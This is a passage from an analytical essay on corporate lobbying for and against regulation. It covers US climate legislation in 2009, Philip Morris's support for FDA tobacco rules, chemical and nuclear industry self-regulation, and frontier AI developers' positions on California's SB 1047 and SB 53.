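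The supplementary material to *The Enemy of My Enemy* estimates that at least 35% of the companies that lobbied on the bill supported it, and that 32% of those supporters were electric utilities.

Alcoa, the aluminium producer, is Kennard's leading example, but it fits the model imperfectly. According to its later accounts, long-term contracts supplied nearly 70% of its smelting with hydroelectric power. Its competitor Noranda's only American smelter, in Missouri, bought electricity from a utility that burned almost only coal. Alcoa campaigned for the bill, and Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. But Kennard also notes that a London exchange sets the price of aluminium and that producers cannot pass on their costs. If so, a burden on Noranda would barely raise the price Alcoa received. Alcoa may have expected to take over Noranda's customers, or it may have valued the bill's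 special provisions for energy-intensive industries that face foreign competition.

### Fixed costs and company size

A carbon price adds to the cost of each unit a company produces. Other rules impose costs that barely depend on output, such as a testing laboratory or a team of compliance lawyers. Macedoni and Weinberger give the example of a $500,000 compliance bill, which could bankrupt a company with $2 million in revenue but would barely affect one with $200 billion. If the bill drives small companies out of the market, the survivors pick up their customers. This is one possible reason Philip Morris backed federal tobacco regulation in 2009 while its smaller rivals fought it. Exempting small companies, as the size thresholds in some AI laws do, removes most of large companies' advantage.

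In their model, large companies support a rule that raises fixed costs and small ones oppose it. If a rule raises every company's cost per unit by the same proportion, none gains, so none lobbies for it. This is consistent with Kennard's model, in which companies face different costs per unit. Together, the models describe two ways a company can gain from a rule that raises its rivals' costs. It can comply more cheaply per unit, or it can spread a fixed cost over more sales.

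*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) tests this on more than 20,000 American lobbying reports. Companies must disclose what they lobbied on but not which side they took, so the researchers classified a sample by hand and trained software to sort the rest. A company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same capital. The link between sales and support was strongest in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs were mainly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys.

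Among companies of the same size, those with more physical capital or debt tended to oppose stricter rules. A chemical plant with billions of dollars of specialised equipment is expensive to adapt, while a company whose main asset is intellectual property can adjust more easily. Power and oil companies are both very large and very capital-intensive, so the study's findings on size and physical capital lead to opposite predictions for them.

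The direction of the size effect is more reliable than its magnitude. The 2024 draft of *Lobbying for Regulations* starts with about 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 and narrows them to 127,850 that concern relevant rules and come from listed companies. Among the 3,086 reports classified by hand, 79% of those with a clear position supported stricter rules. Software then sorted the full set, assigning a position to about 33,000 reports and labelling 97% of them as support. Its accuracy in testing was 81% to 86%, so misclassified reports could easily outnumber the few labelled as opposition.

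The estimated effect of size was also tiny in that draft. By the main estimate, a company with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. The later version used fewer reports and compared companies with equal capital, and its estimate is many times larger. An estimate that changes this much between versions is a poor basis for predicting what any particular company will do.

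Another weakness of the lobbying reports is that companies write them. One report in the sample records "support" for a resolution that would have struck down EPA's finding on greenhouse gases, so a simple word search would have misclassified it. The software is supposed to catch such cases, but it cannot detect when a company describes its aims favourably. The 2024 draft classifies ExxonMobil as lobbying for stricter regulation in every case where its position could be determined.

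### The coalition behind the bill

Alcoa, BP, Caterpillar, DuPont and the utilities Duke Energy and PG&E were among the founders of the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies and environmental organisations that asked Congress for a national limit on emissions. DuPont had already dealt with the ozone treaty. Kennard reports that the House bill closely followed the group's draft.

| Company | Main business in 2009 | Position on the bill | Likely reason |
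|---|---|---|---|
| Exelon | Nuclear power | Supported | Higher electricity prices, few permits to buy |
| PG&E | Nuclear, hydroelectric and gas power | Supported | Low emissions, already subject to California's climate law |
| Duke | Coal, some nuclear | Supported | Free permits, fear of EPA rules |
| American Electric Power (AEP) | Coal | Supported | Free permits, fear of EPA rules |
| Southern | Coal | Opposed | Cost of replacing or running coal plants |
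| ExxonMobil | Oil and gas | Opposed | Few free permits for refiners |

Exelon's interest is the easiest to calculate. A typical gas plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant about 1 ton. At an illustrative $15 a ton, permits would cost the gas plant $6 per megawatt-hour and the coal plant $15. In wholesale markets where gas plants set the price, electricity would sell for about $6 more per megawatt-hour. The coal plant would earn $9 less, while a nuclear plant, which needs no permits, would keep the whole $6. A company whose reactors produced 100 million megawatt-hours a year would collect an extra $600 million, and Exelon's reactors produced more than that.

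PG&E was in a similar position, and California had also passed its own climate law in 2006. A national limit would impose on companies elsewhere some of the burden PG&E already expected to carry.

Duke and AEP burned a great deal of coal, so neither Kennard's model nor the wholesale price can explain why they agreed. The bill offered the electricity industry about a third of all permits free in the early years, most of them through the local distributors that served households. For a utility emitting 100 million tons a year, permits at $15 would cost $1.5 billion. If free permits covered 80% of its emissions, it would pay $300 million. After the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling, the alternative was regulation by the EPA, which had no power to give a utility $1.2 billion a year to offset its costs.

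By this reasoning, Duke's and AEP's support was strategic, while Exelon's was sincere. The asset test doesn't explain every company's position, since Southern relied on coal about as much as Duke did and still fought the bill. Duke and Southern may have judged the chance of EPA action differently, or Southern may have expected to defeat both the bill and any EPA action.

The free permits were a concession needed to build a broad coalition. They could have weakened low-emission companies' support, as Kennard's result about helping the weaker competitor predicts, but they did not remove Exelon's advantage. A coal plant that used a free permit could not sell it, so the permit price would still raise wholesale electricity prices.

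Oil refiners received a much worse offer. They would have had to hold permits for the emissions from the fuel they sold, and the bill gave them only about 2% of the permits free.

### Public support and private lobbying

The other test of sincere support is whether a company takes the same position in every forum. An earlier draft of *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024), a study of lobbying disclosures, notes that companies usually lobby behind the scenes and sometimes contradict their public commitments when they do.

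Some members of the 2009 coalition gave something up to pass this test. PG&E and Exelon left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that September because it opposed climate legislation. Duke left a coal industry lobby for the same reason but stayed in the Chamber. BP belonged to both the Climate Action Partnership and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main association, which organised rallies against the bill in August 2009. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, while the Senate was still considering climate legislation.

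The pattern continued after the bill failed. In 2015 EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from existing power plants. Subsidiaries of Southern sued to block it, and PG&E went to court to defend it. Duke and AEP helped fund the Utility Air Regulatory Group, an industry body that also sued. The two companies had wanted a law with free permits, and EPA's rule offered no such compensation, so their opposition is consistent with the view that they supported the 2009 bill for strategic reasons.

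ExxonMobil's record is the hardest to interpret. Kennard writes that the company denied the threat of climate change until 2014, when a change of leadership brought a grudging acknowledgement. That date looks too late, because ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009. Congress was then preparing a cap-and-trade bill, so endorsing a tax also gave the company a reason to oppose the measure that might pass.

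In 2017 ExxonMobil became a founding supporter of the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed a carbon tax of $40 a ton with the revenue going back to households. In exchange, the government would repeal much of EPA's regulation of carbon, and the original version also protected companies from climate lawsuits. An oil and gas company could plausibly gain an advantage over coal producers from such a plan, because the tax on coal would be more than twice the tax on gas for the same amount of electricity. The company could also pass most of the tax on petrol on to drivers, who have few short-term alternatives.

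In June 2021 Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast a covert recording of Keith McCoy, one of ExxonMobil's senior lobbyists in Washington, made by Greenpeace investigators posing as recruiters. McCoy said that a carbon tax would not happen because no politician would propose a tax on all Americans, and that supporting one gave the company a "talking point". He also said the company had joined outside groups to work against early climate efforts. The chief executive, Darren Woods, said the comments did not represent the company's position, and McCoy apologised. The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil's membership that August.

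McCoy may have been showing off to a prospective employer, and one lobbyist's opinion does not establish why a company adopted a policy. But his account makes economic sense. A company that expects a proposal to fail loses nothing by endorsing it, even if it does not want the proposal to become law. Neither the asset test nor a lobbying report can detect this, because both show whether the company supports a rule, not whether it expects the rule to pass.

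ExxonMobil had more at stake in the regulation of methane, the main component of natural gas. In 2020 the first Trump administration removed federal limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells, although ExxonMobil, Shell and BP had asked it to keep federal regulation. Many smaller producers welcomed the change. Inspecting a well for leaks costs about the same whether it produces a lot or a little, so the rule weighed most on companies with many low-output wells. Macedoni and Weinberger predict this division by size, whereas the industry's heavy capital would otherwise suggest opposition. The large companies also had reason to support limits because they were selling gas as a cleaner alternative to coal, and leaks undermine that claim.

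### Where the companies stand in 2025 and 2026

Lobbying on climate policy still leans against limits. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimate that listed American companies spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate measures and $195,000 lobbying for them. Opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses and supporters do more green innovation, as one would expect from their interests. The spending gap is narrower than the industry's reputation suggests, but spending does not measure influence.

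Politics has moved strongly against carbon limits. In June 2025 EPA proposed to repeal its carbon standards for power plants, and it later withdrew the endangerment finding that supported its vehicle rules. Kennard's model predicts that companies that would gain from a limit will go quiet in these conditions, and no coalition like the one in 2009 exists today.

The companies have also changed. Exelon moved its power plants into a new company, Constellation, in 2022 and now only delivers electricity, so it no longer owns the reactors that gave it a reason to want a carbon price. Constellation owns them, but in January 2025 it agreed to buy Calpine, one of the largest owners of gas plants, which would add large emissions. PG&E is still subject to California's carbon market, which the state extended to 2045 in September 2025.

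The coal-burning utilities have moved away from limits as electricity demand has grown. In 2025 North Carolina's legislature dropped a requirement that Duke cut its emissions there by 70% by 2030, after the company told regulators it needed more time. Southern's Georgia subsidiary won approval the same year to keep running coal units it had planned to close. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for these utilities, had already sued in 2024 over EPA's plan to base its standards on carbon capture.

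ExxonMobil now promotes better measurement of emissions more than a tax on them. In October 2025 it helped launch Carbon Measures, a coalition that wants companies to track the carbon in each product. That month it also sued California over two state laws that require large companies to report their emissions and climate risks, arguing that the laws force it to endorse methods it disagrees with. Measuring and reporting emissions does not limit them, so even the company's most visible climate initiative would not restrict its sales of oil and gas.

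The oil industry does not want EPA to lose all its authority, however. In January 2026 the American Petroleum Institute said that it supported ending the endangerment finding for vehicles but not for stationary sources such as refineries and power plants. One reason may be that EPA's authority helps protect companies from lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by several states against AEP, Southern, Xcel and other power companies because Congress had already given EPA the job of regulating their emissions. An industry can therefore be better off when an agency has the authority to limit emissions but doesn't use it than when the agency is strict or has no authority.

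### Why a leader rarely asks for a limit on itself

Kennard's model shows why an advantage over rivals seldom leads a company to accept a smaller business. In equilibrium, each company's profit equals the square of its output, so a rule that made a company sell less would also make it earn less. A company would therefore support only a rule under which it expected to grow. In the worked example, the rule raised company i's sales from 3.33 to 3.53 units and cut its rival's from 3.33 to 2.73.

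Exelon and Xcel asked for rules that mainly burdened their competitors, and the oil companies that endorsed a carbon tax did not ask for a cap on oil production.

A limit on output can raise companies' profits if it binds them all equally and adds nothing to their costs. With no rule, the two companies in the example produce 6.67 units between them and earn 11.1 each. If the government capped each at 2.5 units, the price would rise from 3.33 to 5, and each would earn 12.5 while selling a quarter less. Competition law forbids companies to arrange this among themselves. A cap can therefore appeal even to a market leader, but only if it believes that the government will hold its rivals to the same limit and that no new competitor can enter the market without being bound by it. Customers would pay the higher price, and the leader would give up hope of taking its rival's share.

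## Damage to reputation: Philip Morris, chemicals and nuclear power

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, went to court in the 1990s to stop the FDA from regulating cigarettes. It then spent most of the next decade lobbying Congress to give the FDA that power. As the market leader, it could expect a costly rule to hurt its rivals more, as Exelon expected of a carbon price. But its executives also wrote a great deal about the public's low opinion of the company, in internal documents that the lawsuits of the 1990s forced it to release.

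### What a bad name costs

Most smokers are addicted, and few give up a brand because they dislike its maker, so a bad reputation hurts a cigarette company less directly. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone's 2005 study of the company's internal documents, points to a lower share price, weaker political influence and poor employee morale. A bad reputation can also turn juries against the company.

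Investors pay less for a dollar of profit if they doubt that the profit will last. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year and its shares trade at 12 times earnings, or $60 billion in total. If a bad reputation lowers that multiple to 10, shareholders lose $10 billion even if the company's earnings don't change. In practice, this loss is hard to separate from the effect of lawsuits, which investors in cigarette companies also feared.

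Politicians are also reluctant to side publicly with a company that voters dislike. Steve Parrish, who ran corporate affairs at Philip Morris, told stock analysts in 1999 that a better image would let the company take its "rightful place in the social, political, and economic mainstream".

*What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) reproduces a 1998 survey of morale at Philip Morris. Employees rated statements from 1 to 5, and managers treated any score of 3.2 or below as a weakness. "There is good morale in the company" scored 2.3, and the statement that employees could believe what senior management said scored 2.8. The same employees gave the company 3.8 for social responsibility, so they seem to have distrusted their managers more than they disapproved of the business. In 1996 the company had begun Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation, partly so that it could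 hire good staff, according to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009).

The companies had long defended themselves in court by saying that smokers chose to smoke. This defense required them to deny that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an industry memo that called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". By the late 1990s the denial had become a liability. In 1994 seven tobacco chief executives had sworn before Congress that nicotine was not addictive, and the leaked documents made it easy to portray them as liars. When Philip Morris held focus groups on corporate responsibility in 2000, members of the public said they wanted an apology.

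### From the courts to Congress

In August 1996 the FDA declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes medical devices for delivering it. Its rules would have restricted advertising seen by children and required every pack to carry the words "Nicotine-Delivery Device". Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. In 1997 they accepted limited FDA authority as part of the tobacco resolution, but the Senate's harsher bill failed the following year.

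Philip Morris began to discuss a new policy in October 1998. Landman, writing for the watchdog site PR Watch, describes a memo from that year in which company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended that Philip Morris campaign for regulation to preserve the status quo. In a company legal paper from the same year, quoted by Glantz and colleagues, "reasonable" regulation meant that adults could go on accepting the inherent risks of smoking, while the government kept smokers informed and made sure that manufacturers did not add further risks. This arrangement would also help the company in court, because it could tell a jury that it had met federal standards and that informing smokers was the government's job.

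In 1999 the company named its wider effort Societal Alignment, meaning that it would meet society's expectations of a company that sells a dangerous product. The programme included a new corporate name (Altria, announced in 2001), advertisements about the company's charitable giving, and campaigns against youth smoking.

In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA power over tobacco. Philip Morris had won, but soon afterwards it began to publicise its support for regulation. DuPont, by contrast, had stopped its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded. The ruling, however, reduced the chance of tobacco regulation only in the near term. Philip Morris told its board that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a future Democratic one. By the rule for when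 a company gives in, this was a good time to settle, because the ruling let the company bargain without stricter regulation already in force.

### What the company told different audiences

Before explaining its change of position in detail, Philip Morris commissioned 12 focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons, such as predictable rules and fewer lawsuits, more plausible than moral ones. The company therefore chose to emphasise stability, predictability and uniformity, along with the idea that only informed adults should smoke. In March 2001, however, Parrish presented regulation to the board as part of a plan to end the company's isolation and have people regard it as a normal, legitimate corporation.

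The company's polling that month suggested that this would work. Half of the adults polled had an unfavourable image of Philip Morris, but the share fell to 35% once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. Other polling was meant to show politicians that the public wanted a compromise. Pollsters first asked voters about two extremes. Some 53% agreed that tobacco needed no further regulation, and 41% agreed that the government should regulate the industry nearly out of existence. The pollsters then offered a middle course close to the company's proposal, and 70% accepted it. People who have just considered two extremes are likely to find a compromise attractive, so the 70% is weak evidence of how many would have chosen it over a stricter law.

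The company's market research also pointed to a public health risk. According to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

Philip Morris privately did much of the drafting. Its law firm wrote model legislation, and its lobbyists gave bill language to members of Congress. In 2001 it favoured two Republican bills, one by Representative Tom Davis and one by Senator Bill Frist. Its public relations firm appears to have prepared a packet for Davis that included talking points, an op-ed and a letter to constituents who disliked the bill. Publicly, Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not back it. Open support from a cigarette company could have led to the bill's defeat, so Philip Morris supported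 it more strongly in private than in public, which is an unusual way to fail the consistency test.

Philip Morris's support had limits. In early 2000 Frist's staff were drafting a provision to repeal the federal pre-emption of state warning labels, which courts had also read as blocking some lawsuits. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill with that provision.

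### How much the documents prove

In the summer of 2004, McDaniel and Malone searched an online archive of industry documents for Philip Morris papers written since October 1998. They began with the terms "FDA", "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment", and took further search terms from the documents they found. Of more than 18,000 results, about 3,000 were relevant. They arranged these in chronological order as a case study and concluded that the company wanted to improve its image, gain legitimacy and change the climate for litigation.

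Internal papers are better evidence of motive than public statements, because a company has less reason to present itself favourably in them. But one of the three starting search terms was the name of the company's image programme, so the search was likely to find papers about image. Public relations staff and lobbyists also write more about reputation than staff in departments such as finance. Most of the papers date from 2000 and 2001, and the archive held only 115 from 2003 and none from 2004, so the papers cannot show what the company was thinking when the law passed.

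In late 2000 Mike Szymanczyk, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, set up a 23-member task force and asked it to "redefine the role of a corporation in American society". According to *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012), the task force spent nine months trying to say what good the company did, and repeatedly asked "Why do we exist?" An April 2001 draft of the company's principles promised policies that would benefit future generations. Managers removed that promise, and the version that employees received in October committed the company to providing returns to its parent company.

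The youth smoking programme followed the same pattern. The company asked employees for ways to reduce youth smoking and received between 180 and 240 ideas from 1999 to 2002. It rewarded three, all of them about education or publicity, and rejected a suggestion to support a national minimum smoking age of 21. Altria endorsed that age in 2019, when it owned 35% of Juul, an e-cigarette maker that many people blamed for a surge in teenage vaping. Congress adopted it that December.

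Not all employees pushed the company towards restraint. Some worried that the youth programme would put the company out of business if it succeeded. In a focus group about an advertisement that said light cigarettes were no safer than others, one employee asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?"

### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Critics of the 2009 law argued that Philip Morris supported it because it would lock in the company's lead. They called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand. According to Macedoni and Weinberger, the strongest opposition came from smaller cigarette makers such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which lacked Philip Morris's scale. The fixed costs of testing and reporting would have hurt the makers of discount brands such as Bronco and Roger most.

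Fixed costs are a weaker explanation for why Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, because they were the second- and third-largest cigarette companies and could afford compliance lawyers. Both had other reasons. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from Marlboro. The law also required FDA approval for new products but exempted those on the market by 15 February 2007. Lorillard earned most of its revenue from Newport, a menthol brand, and the law let the FDA ban menthol later. Glantz and colleagues think that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company led the market.

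Market lead cannot be the whole explanation, because Philip Morris already led the market in 1996, when it sued to stop the FDA. By 2000, the company had lost much of its standing with the public and had agreed to huge settlements. The terms on offer had also improved. The FDA's original plan treated cigarettes as medical devices, and a device that is unsafe when used as intended might not stay on sale. Reputation cannot fully explain the change either. Altria spun off the food company Kraft in 2007, so it no longer had grocery brands to protect from the bad name of cigarettes, but it still backed the law two years later. Most likely, reputation and lawsuits made the company willing to accept regulation, and its lead over rivals made this particular law attractive.

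### What the law did

In 2004, Philip Morris and several large health groups backed a bill that passed the Senate but not the House. Givel (2005) compared every section of the bill with the company's internal statement of principles and found almost complete agreement. Congress passed a similar law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009. The final law included some of the company's more detailed demands from 2000 and 2001 but not others.

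| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2000–01 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Cigarettes, not medical devices | Tobacco products, with their own rules |
| Nicotine | FDA could not eliminate it | FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Sale to adults | Adults' "right" to smoke respected | FDA may not ban cigarettes |
| Warnings on packs | Text only, a quarter of the pack | Large graphic warnings, front and back |
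| "Light" and "ultra light" labels | Allowed | Banned unless the FDA approves |
| Reduced-risk products | Judged by effect on individual smokers | Judged by effect on the whole population |
| Pre-emption of state rules | Kept | Lifted for marketing, kept for labels and product standards |

The company kept the right to sell cigarettes containing nicotine to adults, which its business most depended on. It lost on warnings and on "light" labels, which had made smoking look less dangerous than it was. The law also applied the marketing limits that the FDA had tried to impose in 1996, banned fruit and candy flavours, and charged the industry fees to pay for its own regulation.

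Some of these limits took effect quickly. The flavour ban began in September 2009, and "light" labels disappeared in 2010. But the measures most likely to reduce sales have stalled. Tobacco companies sued over the graphic warnings, a court struck down the first version in 2012, and another court postponed the second in January 2025. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022. In January 2025 it withdrew that proposal and proposed a cap that would cut the nicotine in a typical cigarette by about 95%. Sixteen years after the law passed, no rule on menthol or nicotine was final. Glantz and colleagues had warned in 2009 that the law required the FDA to consider technical feasibility and the risk of smuggling before it set a product standard, and that this would give the industry grounds for years of lawsuits.

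Smoking fell from about 21% of adults in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but the law caused only part of the decline. The rate had already been falling for decades, Congress raised the cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in 2009, and many smokers have since switched to e-cigarettes.

The law did produce one result that Philip Morris had planned for. In 2001 the company's staff wanted the FDA to distinguish products that reduce exposure to toxins from products proven to reduce disease, so that it could advertise the former without waiting for long-term evidence. The law makes this distinction, and in 2020 the FDA used it to let IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, be marketed with a claim of reduced exposure but not of reduced risk. Philip Morris International, which Altria had spun off in 2008, makes IQOS.

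### Responsible Care after Bhopal

A bad reputation often belongs to a whole industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. Companies therefore have a reason to act together, but each also has a reason to leave the work to the others.

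In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve, so a company could satisfy the pollution prevention code either by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

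*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members had cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database that began in 1987 under a disclosure law Congress had passed in response to Bhopal. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

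Because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, they weighted each by its toxicity:

*weight = 1 ÷ the smallest accidental release, in pounds, that requires emergency action*

A pound of arsenic, which has a threshold of one pound, therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a threshold of 5,000. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more.

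Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to gain from repairing the industry's reputation. In the simpler of two statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second model controlled for lasting differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But its estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, and weaker that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

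The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, part of its effect was to protect members from criticism. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders had trouble telling diligent members from negligent ones.

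Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme. The association later strengthened it, and Basta reports in the trade press that compliance and audits became mandatory. King and Lenox's results apply to the programme before it had these requirements.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they still fund. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect every plant and grades what they find. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards, and gives INPO much of the credit.

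| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Five years after Bhopal | Nine months after Three Mile Island |
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | Every utility with a nuclear plant |
| What it assesses | Whether a company has certain procedures | How well a plant runs |
| Who assesses | The company itself | Visiting teams of experienced operators |
| Consequence of failure | Possible expulsion | Low grade in front of peers, possible referral to the regulator, trouble with insurance |

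Peer pressure worked partly because the group was small and its members did not compete much. Most utilities had a local monopoly and charged prices set by state regulators, so they could share what they knew and recover the cost of safety from their customers. INPO keeps its grades confidential, but it shares them with the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a poorly run plant has to face the others. The others had good reason to care, because another meltdown anywhere could have closed well-run plants too. In that sense the utilities were hostages of each other. After the 1979 accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered other plants of the same design to shut down for changes, and for months it issued no new operating licences.

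The peer pressure had force because the regulator could step in. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice taken its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then did its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable body to turn to, and antitrust law restricted the penalties it could impose on its members.

Insurance may also have helped. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, gives it the most weight. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, all reactor owners have to contribute. He says a plant outside INPO would also find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Insurance probably gave utilities a strong reason to stay in INPO, but it is less convincing as their reason for founding it, because in 1979 the most an owner had to contribute was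 $5 million per reactor, far less than the cost of a long shutdown. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988.

The nuclear industry's results are better than the chemical industry's. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), written for a federal commission, reports that the average radiation dose among exposed plant workers had fallen by more than 90% since the accident. Rates of injury and illness were a fifth to a quarter of those at fossil fuel plants. The consultants had eight weeks, relied mostly on documents and could not get an interview at INPO. They could not separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both inspect the same plants and can impose sanctions.

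Critics doubt that the NRC was as strict as this account requires. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed. But no American power reactor melted down in the four decades after Three Mile Island, so the system was at least good enough to prevent the event the industry feared most. Wolak and Taylor think changes in the electricity business since then have strained the system. Many plants now sell power in competitive markets, where money spent on safety reduces profits and the other plants are rivals.

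### When a bad name leads to limits

Philip Morris's poll shows why companies under reputational pressure so often respond with gestures. The company's image improved as soon as people heard that it supported regulation, before any law had passed. A company that can get most of the benefit from an announcement has little reason to accept the limit itself. Similarly, membership of Responsible Care gave chemical companies some protection whether or not their emissions fell. Joining INPO would not have protected nuclear utilities' reputations if another reactor had melted down, so they needed every member to run its reactors safely.

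How much a limit would cost a company also matters. INPO asked utilities to run their plants more carefully, which turned out to make the plants more productive. American reactors produced under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, so utilities lost little by accepting strict inspection. From the start, Philip Morris ruled out removing nicotine, because that would have destroyed its business and no improvement in its image could have made up for the loss.

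Concern for reputation also fades, so a limit that depends on it needs an enforcer whose powers last. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy or unsafe, which suggests that a code may weaken once the public's attention moves on. Philip Morris's campaign, whatever its motive, ended in a statute that also binds Reynolds. The statute let the FDA propose a cap on nicotine in 2025, sixteen years after Philip Morris had stopped needing the agency to improve its image.

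## What frontier AI developers have supported and opposed

The companies that train frontier AI models have asked for regulation since 2023, when hardly any existed. In May of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and withdraw the licence from developers that broke its safety standards. Licensing is a form of restraint, because a company without a licence could not release its model. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the same subcommittee for mandatory testing and audits of powerful new models. In May 2025, however, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to get government approval before a release. By then legislators had written bills, and the companies had supported or opposed them.

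### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for yearly audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. This last rule would have required restraint, and the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

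OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked for amendments, including tighter limits on suing a developer before any harm had happened. After getting several of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies, including some whose employers opposed the bill, urged Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it that September.

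Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Unlike the earlier bill, it lets them release any model they like. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European arrangements, and several trade groups lobbied against the bill. After it became law, OpenAI and Meta welcomed it.

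Anthropic defended this order of priorities for a while. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei's view that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation". By June he had changed his mind, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were not enough.

### One national rule or fifty

Disclosure duties can still form a patchwork if every state writes its own. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, which would not have replaced state rules with a federal one. The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade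 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

xAI went to court as well. It sued California over a law that requires developers to summarise their training data, and it sued Colorado over an AI law that the state replaced with a milder one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

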